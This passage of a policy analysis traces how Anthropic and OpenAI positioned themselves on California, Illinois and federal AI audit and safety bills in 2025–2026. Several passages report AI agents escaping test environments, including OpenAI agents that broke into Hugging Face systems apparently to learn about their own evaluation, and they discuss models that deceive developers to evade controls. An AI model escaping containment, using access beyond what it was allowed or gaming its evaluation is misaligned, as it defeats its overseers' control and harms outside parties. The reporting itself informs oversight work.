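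Anthropic's framework includes several options for funding evaluators but does not settle on one. Governments could pay evaluators, or developers could contribute to a common fund, so that no evaluator depends on a single company. Anthropic also warns of "evaluator shopping", in which developers seek the least demanding evaluator. To prevent this, it suggests that government agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigor of their public reasoning, then randomly assign highly rated ones to developers, especially when the stakes are high. Under SB 813, developers choose and pay their own evaluators. In the long run, Anthropic would like a government agency to be able to do the evaluations itself.

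The framework is less firm about blocking releases than the essay is. Amodei writes that regulators should block or reverse the release of models that don't meet high safety standards. The framework says there should "ultimately" be a way to do this, lists possible approaches, and says policymakers could start with something lighter.

In the approach it describes most fully, an agency could act if a developer skipped a required report or evaluation, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if either of them found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could then seek fines or a ban on deploying further models until the developer fixed the problem. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict models already in use. To prevent overreach, legislators could make the agency go to court for these remedies and bar it from relying on its own assessment of the risk.

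Under that last restriction, an evaluator's finding could lead to a model being pulled from the market, so the rules about who may evaluate would matter much more than they do under SB 813.

Anthropic's commitment to a blocking power may also be weaker than the essay suggests. In October, Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that a leaked draft of a federal bill, which the company had been circulating to lawmakers, would arguably make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release.

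In the June framework, Anthropic still favored federal action but argued that Congress should not override state laws on catastrophic AI risk unless it passes something at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal. Even then, Anthropic argued, Congress should displace state law only for the specific functions the federal law covers, and complying with the federal regime should not give a developer immunity or a presumption against liability under state law. These principles would have made it awkward for Anthropic to endorse the 2025 text of SB 813, which included a presumption in favor of certified developers.

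### August 2026: the endorsement

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted Anthropic's 2024 post, Amodei's essay and the framework at length to explain SB 813 in its analysis for the 1 July hearing. Anthropic had not yet taken a formal position on the bill and was not on the committee's list of registered supporters.

The endorsement came the next month. Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California* attributes the news to an August report by Politico. Gizmodo does not give an exact date, say whether Anthropic sent a letter or made a statement, or quote any words of support. Anthropic does not appear to have published a full explanation of its reasons.

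That leaves open whether Anthropic endorsed SB 813 before or after 24 August, when McNerney removed the standards commission from the bill. If it did so before, it was backing a state body that would set safety standards, which was some way short of the FAA but closer to it than the final law. If it endorsed the bill afterwards, it was backing a scheme to identify competent auditors. Gizmodo's article doesn't settle the timing, because it wrongly describes the signed law as creating the commission.

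The Senate's final analysis, dated 30 August, is better evidence. Its list of supporters included Anthropic and was much shorter than the committee's list in July. Staff had probably updated the list after the amendments. If so, Anthropic supported the scaled-back bill, regardless of when it first declared its support.

Both versions fit the June framework, which recommends publishing standards for evaluators and exploring a licensing system. The framework is therefore the best public guide to why Anthropic might have wanted these bills, though it doesn't mention them. The endorsement is a weak test of how far Anthropic would go, because neither bill requires anything of it as a developer. A Massachusetts Senate proposal is a harder test, since it would require large developers to hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. Anthropic is at odds with other big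 technology companies over that proposal, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

By the time Newsom signed the bills, Anthropic was facing questions about its own conduct. Between July and September, it disclosed that its models had entered outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and publicly warned about the dangers of AI.

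Around this time, Anthropic said in a statement to Politico, quoted by Gizmodo, that the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable way to work together to pace how we release powerful models." Gizmodo does not connect the statement to Anthropic's endorsement of the bills, although a verifiable agreement would need somebody to verify it. Anthropic had endorsed the bills before Coxon resigned, and neither law addresses the pace of releases.

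## OpenAI's move from opposing state rules to backing mandatory audits

In August 2025, a month before Anthropic endorsed SB 53, OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to let developers comply with California's rules by agreeing to follow rules set elsewhere. By late August 2026, it had endorsed an Illinois law that requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, proposed the same requirement nationwide, and asked California to make SB 53 stricter. But its view that states should leave testing frontier models to the federal government hardly changed.

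### The August 2025 letter to Newsom

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to the governor on 11 August 2025. *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025) recommended that California treat a frontier developer as complying with its requirements if the developer had signed a comparable framework, such as the European Union's Code of Practice for AI companies, or made a safety agreement with a relevant US agency. The obvious agency was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Department of Commerce that tests frontier models.

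OpenAI already met the conditions of Lehane's proposal, or nearly did. It had committed to working with CAISI, and the week before the letter it had announced that it would sign the European code. It could therefore have met California's requirements without doing anything new. Taken literally, the proposal also made signing the European code enough, so if a company signed it and then ignored it, California would have had no breach of its own law to pursue.

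The substitutes also required less than SB 53, whose main requirement was publication. OpenAI's arrangement with CAISI covered evaluations of capabilities related to national security, so a company could have let CAISI test its model's hacking ability without ever publishing a safety framework. The European code requires companies to write safety frameworks and model cards (another name for system cards), but not to publish them in full, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*.

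Lehane argued partly on competitive grounds that inconsistent state rules would burden American companies, while Chinese companies would ignore them. In a summary of the letter, OpenAI (2025) warned of a "patchwork" drawn from some 1,000 bills in state legislatures. Lehane also argued that federal and European bodies could carry out reviews "that a state simply cannot do", because some tests need national security expertise and sensitive information. That is probably true of tests for biological weapons. But SB 53 required companies to publish documents and report incidents. A state can enforce those requirements without classified knowledge, and the bill did not require California to run any tests.

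Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing* and a former head of policy research at OpenAI, called the appeal to harmony "very disingenuous", as Transformer reported. He said OpenAI had never set out coherent principles for federal regulation, and he suspected that it really wanted to "make the number of bills go down." He had some grounds for this suspicion, since OpenAI had urged the federal government earlier in 2025 to preempt, or override, state AI laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides*.

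Lehane's letter did not mention the annual audits that SB 53, as then drafted, would have required from 2030. The Legislature removed them within about three weeks, but the timing is only weak evidence that OpenAI was responsible. Transformer describes wider industry lobbying over paperwork, trade secrets and the patchwork of state laws, most of it inside the office of the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener.

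### May 2026: two bills in Illinois

The following spring OpenAI supported a bill in Illinois that would have given developers much more than Lehane had asked Newsom for. SB 3444, which State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced on 4 February 2026, would have protected frontier developers from civil liability when people used their models to cause a catastrophe. PPC Land (2026) puts the threshold at at least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in property damage.

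In return, developers had to meet some basic transparency requirements, including publishing a safety plan. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was notably weak and unlikely to pass. Early drafts of California's SB 813 had also offered developers legal protection, but only if an outside body certified their models.

OpenAI testified for SB 3444 in April, but in May Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told the Illinois Senate in written testimony, "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444." She wrote that OpenAI had backed the bill because it would help harmonize state and national standards, and that the company had been "silent" on the liability provision, which some people had taken for an endorsement. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) reprinted Transformer's report of the testimony.

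The explanation is weak. The shield was the bill's most valuable provision for developers, and a company that testifies for a bill without objecting to a provision is helping that provision pass. The retreat seems to have been real, though. OpenAI also endorsed SB 315, a much stronger bill backed by AI safety organizations, as did Anthropic.

Illinois's SB 315 closely resembled California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act but added annual audits. The RAISE Act had also contained audits until they were removed because of industry opposition, according to the report that Miller reprinted. OpenAI was therefore supporting a requirement in Illinois that had failed in California and New York, the first two states to legislate.

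Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the third state with a safety law for large AI developers and the first to require them to hire auditors (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) gives the date as 7 July, but JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) reports that Pritzker signed it on a Monday, which was the 6th.

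### What the Illinois audit requires

The audit duty applies to very few companies. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a "large frontier developer" as one that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year. The company must retain an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first meets that definition, whichever is later.

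The auditor checks compliance with one section of the act, which requires the company to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning certain incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. In the framework, the company must explain how it sets its risk thresholds, protects its unreleased models from theft, uses outside assessors and handles dangers from models that only its own staff use.

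The company must follow the framework it publishes, so the auditor has to check whether it does. The act doesn't require the auditor to decide whether the framework is good enough or whether a particular model is safe, so a company with a vague framework would pass more easily. The mandatory audit also doesn't cover the rules on reporting incidents to the state and protecting whistleblowers, which are in other sections.

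**Who may audit.** Illinois requires the auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may not make any payment depend on the result. Illinois has no registry of auditors and no equivalent of an IVO, so the company must judge whether an auditor is competent, at the risk that the Attorney General will disagree. California's approach is to vet auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. GovOps's deadline for publishing its IVO criteria happens to be the day the Illinois duty begins.

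**Access.** The company must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the act. It may impose security rules, such as making the auditor read documents on its premises, limiting notes and copies, and requiring confidentiality. These are sensible precautions for secrets that foreign governments would like to steal, but a company could also use them to make an audit slow and unpleasant. The act refers only to "materials" and does not expressly guarantee interviews with staff or direct use of the models, both of which Brundage and colleagues consider important.

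In its report, the auditor must state whether the company has substantially complied. If the company has materially deviated from the requirements, the auditor must describe and explain the deviation and recommend any improvements. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the company has appointed senior people to run them and given them real power. The auditor describes its methods and the information it reviewed, and lists the people who took part and any conflicts of interest they have. The lead auditor signs the report.

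Under the enacted Illinois law, the company must publish a high-level summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The company must also send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The California Assembly committee's July analysis of SB 813 mentioned only the published summary, not the public release of the redacted report.

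However, the company redacts the report itself. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify what it removes. The act lets state officials request only the redacted version. If the company had imposed confidentiality, an auditor who thought it had hidden an embarrassing finding could not simply publish that finding. Anthropic's June framework, by contrast, would give evaluators broad freedom to publish.

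A company that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. For the smallest company the law covers, the first penalty would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue. A company also violates the law if it fails to follow its own framework. A bad audit report is not itself a violation, but the Attorney General could use it to find such failures.

The act also includes a stricter version of what Lehane had asked Newsom for. Illinois can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that developers may follow instead of the state's rules, but only if its requirements for incident reporting and independent audits are substantially equivalent or stricter. A developer that chooses this route violates Illinois law if it falls short of the federal standard, whereas under Lehane's 2025 proposal signing would have been enough.

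### The federal blueprint

OpenAI released its own plan for federal regulation on 3 June 2026, after the Illinois legislature had passed SB 315 and before Pritzker signed it. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) supplies the federal principles that Brundage had found missing a year earlier. It proposes three separate checks on the most capable developers:

| Check | Who carries it out | When | What it examines |
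|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance audit | An independent third party | Every year | Whether the developer follows safety requirements, including its own framework, and its controls and governance |
| Federal evaluation | CAISI | Before the public release of the most capable models | The model's capabilities, its safeguards and the remaining risk |
| Technical assessment | Organizations that CAISI has certified | Periodically | Progress toward AI that improves itself, internal use of models, security and monitoring |

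The compliance audit closely resembles the one in Illinois. OpenAI adds that common standards should let one audit count in several jurisdictions. The technical assessments would add outside scrutiny of what companies do internally between releases. Illinois already requires large developers to submit summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. Under the blueprint, outside assessors would evaluate that risk. OpenAI is especially concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of more capable AI. A test just before release could miss this if a company kept its strongest models for its own research.

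OpenAI would make CAISI's evaluations mandatory only once the center had enough expertise and capacity. The law would set CAISI a deadline, and if the center missed it for lack of staff or computing power, the developer could release the model without penalty. This would protect developers from delays caused by underfunding, but Congress could also weaken the safeguard by giving CAISI too little money.

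Under the blueprint, CAISI's role would be to evaluate models and recommend changes, "not to approve or block deployments". If CAISI concluded that a model could help someone make a biological weapon and the developer disagreed, the developer could still release the model if it published the findings and explained its response. The proposal Anthropic published the same month would allow the government to eventually stop the release.

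OpenAI's position is defensible because CAISI is a young institution, and an agency with a veto could hold up useful models if it were slow, too cautious or under political pressure. Developers would still have to answer publicly for ignoring its advice. But disclosure is a poor safeguard in the worst cases, since the harm might come before outsiders could react. The limit also fits badly with the blueprint's principle that democratic governments, and not private companies acting alone, must ultimately determine the safeguards. In the example above, the company would have overruled the government's decision that a safeguard was needed.

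A review by the Institute for Security and Technology found a different weakness in the blueprint, arguing that several of its most important duties, including the risk evaluations and third-party audits, depend on methods that do not yet exist. This is more of a problem for judging catastrophic risk than for checking compliance, because an auditor can find out whether a company ran the tests it promised even if nobody is sure how good those tests are.

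OpenAI also wanted Congress to override state laws on the same frontier risks once the federal framework was in place. A national audit would then replace Illinois's. OpenAI opposed "blanket safe harbors" from liability, consistent with Niedermeyer's testimony in May, but this wording does not rule out narrower protections.

### Altman's meetings in Washington

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went to Washington the day the blueprint was released to oppose proposals that would require developers to get government approval for new models. Rozen (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* that Altman would also ask Congress for more money for the Commerce Department's testing. Companies did not have to change their products in response to those tests, and Rozen (2026) wrote in an earlier version of the story that Altman wanted such changes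 to remain voluntary.

OpenAI CEO Sam Altman met with both Republican and Democratic lawmakers, according to CBS News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman meets with lawmakers* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CEO to Share Oversight Ideas in Wake of Trump AI Order* (2026) reported that his planned meetings included the White House, House Speaker Mike Johnson and Senator Bernie Sanders. The day before, President Trump had called on companies to voluntarily share their most advanced models with the government before release.

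In May 2023 Altman endorsed licensing for certain AI models at a Senate hearing, but two years later he told senators that prior government approval would be "disastrous", according to Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025). OpenAI had therefore turned against prior approval at least a year before it backed mandatory audits, and in June 2026 it held both positions. The two positions are compatible because an audit can expose a company's failings without giving anyone the power to stop a release.

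### Reverse federalism

OpenAI calls its plan to get from state laws to a federal one "reverse federalism". Lehane told Politico in May that, with Congress deadlocked, OpenAI wanted a group of big states to "mirror each other to de facto create a national standard" (article reproduced in Encode, 2026). OpenAI described the last step in an August post, saying that the protections the states have in common can become the foundation for a national law (quoted at length in Willing, 2026, *OpenAI's Push on Regulation Could Change How CX Teams Buy and Govern*).

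Nathan Calvin of Encode, the AI policy group, wrote that this "seems kinda like normal federalism to me", as quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. He has a point, since Congress has often copied laws that states tried first. But OpenAI's version is unusual because states would do little experimenting. OpenAI wants them to pass nearly the same law, and then lose the power to regulate the same risks when Congress acts.

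In his 2025 letter, Lehane wanted California to defer to federal and European arrangements, but with this plan he wanted Congress to borrow from the states. Either approach gives developers a single set of rules, which suggests that OpenAI cared more about uniformity than about which government went first.

By the summer the plan was going fairly well. The California, New York and Illinois laws have nearly identical definitions, requirements and enforcement, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The main exception was the Illinois audit, which OpenAI dealt with by adding audits to the common standard. On 15 July, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) listed three core elements for state laws: a safety framework with published risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and "independent,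 objective audits".

OpenAI had endorsed the Illinois bill in May and put annual audits in its blueprint in June, when it could still have asked the state to drop them. This suggests that OpenAI was not merely accepting a law that Pritzker had already signed.

Lehane also warned states that extra provisions risked "policy creep" and a patchwork of laws that would take resources away from safety. He warned against "mission creep" too, arguing that states should not have to manage major national security risks or conduct "highly technical reviews that are better handled by federal experts". Federal experts, he wrote, have the resources, access to classified systems and capacity to work closely with developers. He had made almost the same argument to Newsom eleven months earlier.

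### Whether SB 813 fits that warning

Lehane did not mention SB 813, which then still included the state standards commission. Private IVOs would have done the assessments, but the commission would have had to set criteria for how much risk is acceptable in a frontier model. That is close to the kind of judgment Lehane wanted to leave to the federal government. McNerney removed the commission about two weeks before OpenAI endorsed the bill.

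The final law follows the letter of Lehane's advice on what states should not do, because GovOps will vet auditors and leave the technical work to them. An audit of OpenAI's compliance with SB 53 would also be the kind of check he had named as a core element of state law.

It is harder to reconcile with his reasons. GovOps has to decide whether an applicant can assess the risks of AI systems and has enough technical expertise, which it cannot do well without some expertise of its own. If California lacks the knowledge to tell whether a model could help make a biological weapon, it will also struggle to tell which organizations can. A state designation also cannot give an IVO access to classified information. In the blueprint, OpenAI gave the job of certifying assessors to CAISI.

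In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) acknowledged on 9 September that OpenAI would prefer the federal government to require technical assessments. SB 813 was therefore second best by OpenAI's own account, though I think it was defensible while no federal scheme existed.

OpenAI's reservation was about the level of government, not IVOs themselves. In July Lehane had described proposals in Congress, including one by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, as a productive step with many provisions "worthy of support". Their House draft, which would license IVOs and make large developers retain one, would require far more of OpenAI than SB 813 does. Developers would have to retain an IVO twice a year and give it timely access to staff, records and unredacted materials, as the California Assembly committee explained.

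### August 2026: asking for a stricter SB 53

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an internal test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They were apparently looking for information about the evaluation they were taking.

OpenAI disclosed the incident itself, although California's law did not require it to, The Next Web noted, citing Politico. SB 53 generally requires a report when unauthorized access to a model or loss of control over it leads to injury or damage, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

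The newer Illinois law might not have required a report either. Most of its reportable incidents involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Lawyers could dispute whether the Hugging Face agents met that test. An Illinois audit might have been more useful, because a company's framework must cover the internal use of models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The auditor could have checked whether OpenAI contained its agents as it had promised, although a yearly audit could easily have come too late.

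In a LinkedIn post on 21 August, quoted by Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53. The changes would require developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. Developers would also need stronger cybersecurity throughout development to stop models from getting around their internal controls.

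In the wording that Engadget quoted, OpenAI's first request covered only cases in which a model might get past another organization's defenses and expose its confidential information. That fits the Hugging Face break-in well, but it would leave out an agent that ran out of control only inside OpenAI's own network, which the second request might cover. A company could also detect a break-in through monitoring and not tell the victim. Lehane wrote in a September post that OpenAI had also advocated in California for a duty to notify affected organizations.

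Neither of the two amendments OpenAI requested would have restored the annual audit that the Legislature removed from SB 53 in 2025. The audit requirement was the most obvious difference between the California and Illinois laws, and OpenAI had a good reason to ask for it because it wanted states to mirror each other. The legislative session was almost over, which may explain the omission. According to The Next Web, even the two requested changes might not have passed in time.

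The request was still a big change for a company that had lobbied against SB 53 the year before and supported it only after Newsom signed it. Calvin, who had followed OpenAI's dealings with the bill, found its account of that support "a little funny". But he welcomed the substance, because policymakers were still getting used to the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release, and hearing this from OpenAI helped.

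That August, Lehane also told the Guardian that a national law should include mandatory safety standards and a mechanism for pausing, according to The Next Web. The report does not make clear who would decide on a pause. If he meant that the government could order one, OpenAI had begun to move away from the limit on government power in its June blueprint.

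## OpenAI's endorsement on the day of the signing

The Legislature had already passed SB 813 and AB 1405 when OpenAI endorsed them. The Assembly and the Senate approved the final text of SB 813 on 30 August, and the bill reached Governor Newsom on 8 September. On 9 September OpenAI published a post by Lehane backing these two bills and two others, and Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 the same day. Lehane described all four as "headed to Governor Newsom", so he evidently wrote the post before the signing.

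### What the endorsement could still affect

OpenAI's support came too late to shape the bill's text. A California governor can sign a bill, veto it or let it become law without a signature, but cannot rewrite it. McNerney had made his last changes on 26 August, and a developer that wanted stricter or looser criteria for IVOs had to ask before the votes on 30 August. OpenAI may have done so in private, but the Senate's final analysis lists it as neither a supporter nor an opponent of the bill.

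The endorsement could still have helped to prevent a veto. Newsom had until 30 September to decide, and in 2024 he had vetoed SB 1047, a much broader bill on frontier AI. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) recalls that he objected to SB 1047 because it would apply stringent standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether the system was used in a high-risk environment. He had little reason to repeat that objection to SB 813, which sets no standards for models and which developers can ignore.

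Newsom also had several reasons to sign without hearing from OpenAI. No senator had voted against the final bill, and Anthropic had endorsed it in August. According to McNerney's office, the bill put into law one of the main recommendations of the governor's expert panel on AI. Newsom signed it one day after it reached him and three weeks before his deadline, which suggests that he had decided before Lehane's post appeared. OpenAI could have told his office of its support earlier, but there is no public evidence that it did.

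The post was more likely to matter after the signing, because GovOps still has to write the criteria for IVOs, with advice from working groups that must include engineers from AI companies. Its public endorsement of the law will make it a little harder for OpenAI to argue during that process that California should not vet auditors at all.

OpenAI was also addressing Congress. IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, cites a Punchbowl News report that OpenAI emailed congressional offices on 9 September, urging them to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation". Lehane also devoted much more of his post to Congress than to California.

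### Lehane's reasons for SB 813 and AB 1405

Lehane set out a four-part plan: binding national rules, state laws until Congress passes the national rules, standards that the leading AI companies agree among themselves, and international standards. The international standards would include rules on when to slow or stop development. The California bills belong to the second part. He wanted Congress to act before its adjournment, due in December according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). The national rules would apply only to the handful of well-funded companies at the frontier.

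He explained SB 813 more fully than the other audit bill. It would create a process for designating qualified, independent organizations that can assess AI risks. OpenAI would rather have Congress require such assessments, he wrote, because federal policymakers can set consistent standards for assessors' qualifications, their security, and their access to highly sensitive information. Until Congress acts, he said, California can "help establish the rules of the road" for a national system.

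SB 813 covers auditors' qualifications and some of the security problem, but not access, which each auditor has to negotiate with the developer. If Congress borrows from California, it will have a worked-out way to judge an auditor's competence and conflicts of interest, but almost nothing on what the auditor may see.

SB 813 does not require assessments, and developers are free never to hire an IVO. Lehane described the bill accurately but did not mention this. He also wrote that OpenAI prefers assessments "to be required at the federal level", which makes it sound as though SB 813 requires them at the state level. A federal law of the kind he described would create a new duty rather than move an existing one from state to federal law. Someone who read only the post could easily conclude that OpenAI had accepted compulsory assessments in California.

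The endorsement covers AB 1405 in one sentence, which lists the bill's requirements for auditors (registration, independence, transparency and accountability) but gives no reason for supporting them. The closest thing to a reason is Lehane's general description of all four bills as serious efforts that can protect people now, show what workable safeguards look like, and help build momentum for federal action.

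"Now" is a loose description of the two audit bills, because GovOps has until 2028 to write its criteria and until 2029 to open the registry. The second reason fits the bills better, since by 2028 Congress could see what California required of an IVO and how many organizations had applied.

### The bills OpenAI had not endorsed before

Near the end of the passage on California, Lehane acknowledged, "Some of these bills we did not endorse in the past". He wrote that OpenAI now supported them after reconsidering in light of a recent jump in capabilities.

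He did not name the bills. SB 1119 is the least likely candidate, because OpenAI had written to Newsom in support of it twelve days earlier, citing its own work on products for teenagers. That leaves SB 813, AB 1405 and AB 1864. "Did not endorse" is also weaker than "opposed". OpenAI could have lobbied against a bill, had no view on it, or never looked at it closely.

The jump itself is easier to identify. Elsewhere in the post Lehane pointed to three developments:

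- the capabilities of Astra, OpenAI's new model;
- early evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, including agents that can do some tasks that would take skilled researchers several days;
- an essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who called for "extreme caution" about the rapid rise of machine intelligence.

Lehane added that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement is not happening today, and that OpenAI should not pursue it until it can be done safely. He did not connect any of this to a particular bill. Advances in the models could explain support for AB 1864, since a more capable model might give better help to someone trying to make a pathogen. The explanation is less clear for SB 813, because the bill had changed too. The version OpenAI endorsed in September no longer included the state commission that was in the July version.

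Lehane also wrote that OpenAI would support serious proposals "even when they are not exactly what we would have designed", which probably best summarizes the company's position on SB 813.

### SB 1119 and AB 1864

The four bills regulate quite different people, and only one of them makes an AI company undergo an audit.

| Bill | Who has to comply | Audit duty for AI companies | OpenAI's first dated support | Newsom's signature |
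|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Organizations seeking IVO status | None | 9 September | 9 September |
| AB 1405 | AI auditors | None | 9 September | 9 September |
| SB 1119 | Companies that run companion chatbots | Independent child safety audits | 28 August | 10 September |
| AB 1864 | Companies that make DNA to order, and makers of DNA synthesis machines | None | 9 September | 30 September |

**SB 1119** covers companion chatbots, which can keep up a humanlike relationship with a user. Senator Steve Padilla wrote the bill with Assemblymembers Buffy Wicks and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who also wrote AB 1405. In a letter to Newsom dated 28 August, OpenAI (2026) said it "strongly supports" the bill and listed the provisions it liked. These provisions require companies to determine a user's age, look for safety risks before offering a product to young people, and undergo independent audits. Companies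 must also protect minors from harmful content, give parents some control, direct young people in danger to crisis services, and limit targeted advertising.

Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president for global policy, signed the letter and spent much of it on ChatGPT for Teens, a version that already had many of these features. OpenAI evidently expected the law to apply to ChatGPT and expected to meet much of it without great difficulty. The audits are the part of the law that a company cannot satisfy through its own settings, because someone else has to check its compliance. O'Leary included them in her list without comment. Her only hint of a reservation came near the end, where she wrote that further study during implementation would provide opportunities to improve key provisions.

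Newsom signed a package of children's online safety bills on Thursday, 10 September, according to the Associated Press's *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026). The law firm WilmerHale lists SB 1119 among the bills he signed that day. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the package also limits chatbot sessions and bans teenagers from "addictive" social media.

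SB 1119 matters for the other two laws because it makes some audits mandatory. Those audits will probably examine the controls a company needs to comply with the statute. If so, they will count as covered AI audits, and from 2029 only registered auditors will be able to perform them. The registry would then be used regularly even if no frontier developer ever volunteered to have its SB 53 framework checked.

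OpenAI backed SB 1119, which makes child safety audits mandatory, before it backed either of the laws that make audits voluntary. This is some evidence that its support for audits doesn't depend on being able to decline them. But a child safety audit covers a product that millions of people already use, and the auditor can examine much of it from the outside by posing as a fourteen-year-old. An audit of how OpenAI secures an unreleased model would be far more intrusive, and SB 1119 does not require one.

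**AB 1864**, Assemblymember Marc Berman's bill, covers gene synthesis rather than AI auditing. Gene-synthesis companies make DNA sequences to order, and benchtop machines let laboratories make their own. Someone with a recipe for a dangerous virus might need one of these to produce it. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) summarizes the law as requiring these companies to follow safety guidelines, verify their customers' identities and check the genetic material they send out. Lehane described the guidelines as federal screening standards and called the bill a physical safeguard against biological threats that AI makes easier to carry out.

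AB 1864's screening duties fall on the companies that sell DNA and the machines for making it. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* mistakenly reported that the bill would make AI models follow the screening standards. The error matters in judging OpenAI's support, since the bill imposes no duties on OpenAI. It is still a sensible bill for an AI company to back, because the screening may stop an order if a model's safeguards fail.

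### The CBS News report of 15 September

Six days after the post, Megan Cerullo reported in CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* that OpenAI supported "parts of a bipartisan bill in Congress". The bill would require the biggest developers to let outside auditors examine their models. Her source was Lehane, who had expressed his support at a roundtable with lawmakers in Washington.

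The headline refers to the federal FRONTIER Act, not either of California's audit laws. CBS News had run its inaccurate headline about California "requiring independent audits" only days earlier, so a reader who saw both could easily conclude that OpenAI had endorsed a California audit mandate for frontier models, which does not exist.

The wording fits OpenAI's other commitments much less well. Illinois's law requires annual audits of large developers, but the auditor checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, and OpenAI had backed the law months before. Cerullo mentions the company's support for state legislation separately, as something that came earlier. SB 1119 also requires audits, but they cover chatbots' safety for children.

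Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, a month after circulating the draft that Lehane had praised. Its requirements vary with the size of the developer and include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reporting (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines a frontier model as any foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning.

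That text also uses the term "independent verification organization" (IVO), which adds to the confusion because a federal IVO would differ from a Californian one. Under SB 813, developers choose whether to engage an IVO, whereas the federal bill would require the largest developers to undergo audits.

Sina Finance's *OpenAI支持国会两党AI安全法案，首次赞成强制引入第三方* (2026), a Chinese newswire item from the same day, is more specific about which part of the bill Lehane backed. It reports that he had told the bill's sponsors OpenAI could support the IVO mechanism, which would send outside assessors into the companies to review how they develop and safeguard advanced models. This is a real commitment on the point that California left out, but it falls short of endorsing the bill.

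OpenAI had made a similar distinction in Massachusetts. In his 9 September post, Lehane listed California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as laws OpenAI had supported, but in Massachusetts he claimed support only for the independent audits in the pending legislation. The FRONTIER Act may not have been OpenAI's first choice in Congress. The day before the CBS News report, Gold and Wu (2026) wrote in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI remained most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee.

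On 15 September, Lehane told the sponsors of a federal bill that OpenAI could accept its third-party assessment requirement. CBS News and Sina Finance both called this the first time OpenAI had backed such a requirement at the federal level, but it was the first time only for a particular bill. OpenAI had proposed annual federal audits in its June blueprint, and Lehane again asked Congress for independent-assessment requirements in the September post. A company finds it harder to back away from a statement to a bill's sponsors than from a policy paper.

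The FRONTIER Act could also undo part of what OpenAI had just endorsed in California. Obernolte's office says the bill would create a uniform national standard for transparency, auditing and catastrophic risk reporting. The advocacy group ARI objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill as introduced would preempt state safeguards. Depending on how courts read the preemption language, the bill might displace SB 813 and AB 1405 where they concern catastrophic risks from frontier models, while leaving the registry in place for other audits. That would be consistent with OpenAI's plan for reverse federalism, which always ended with Congress taking over.

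### Newsom's statement and his call for federal rules

Newsom presented the two laws partly as a response to that summer's accidents. "The concerns raised in recent incidents reinforce what California has long recognized," he said in a statement quoted by StateScoop, adding that AI holds extraordinary promise and needs meaningful safeguards. Models from OpenAI and other developers had gained access to outside computer systems during testing, and on the day of the signing Anthropic disclosed its fourth such case, Reuters reported.

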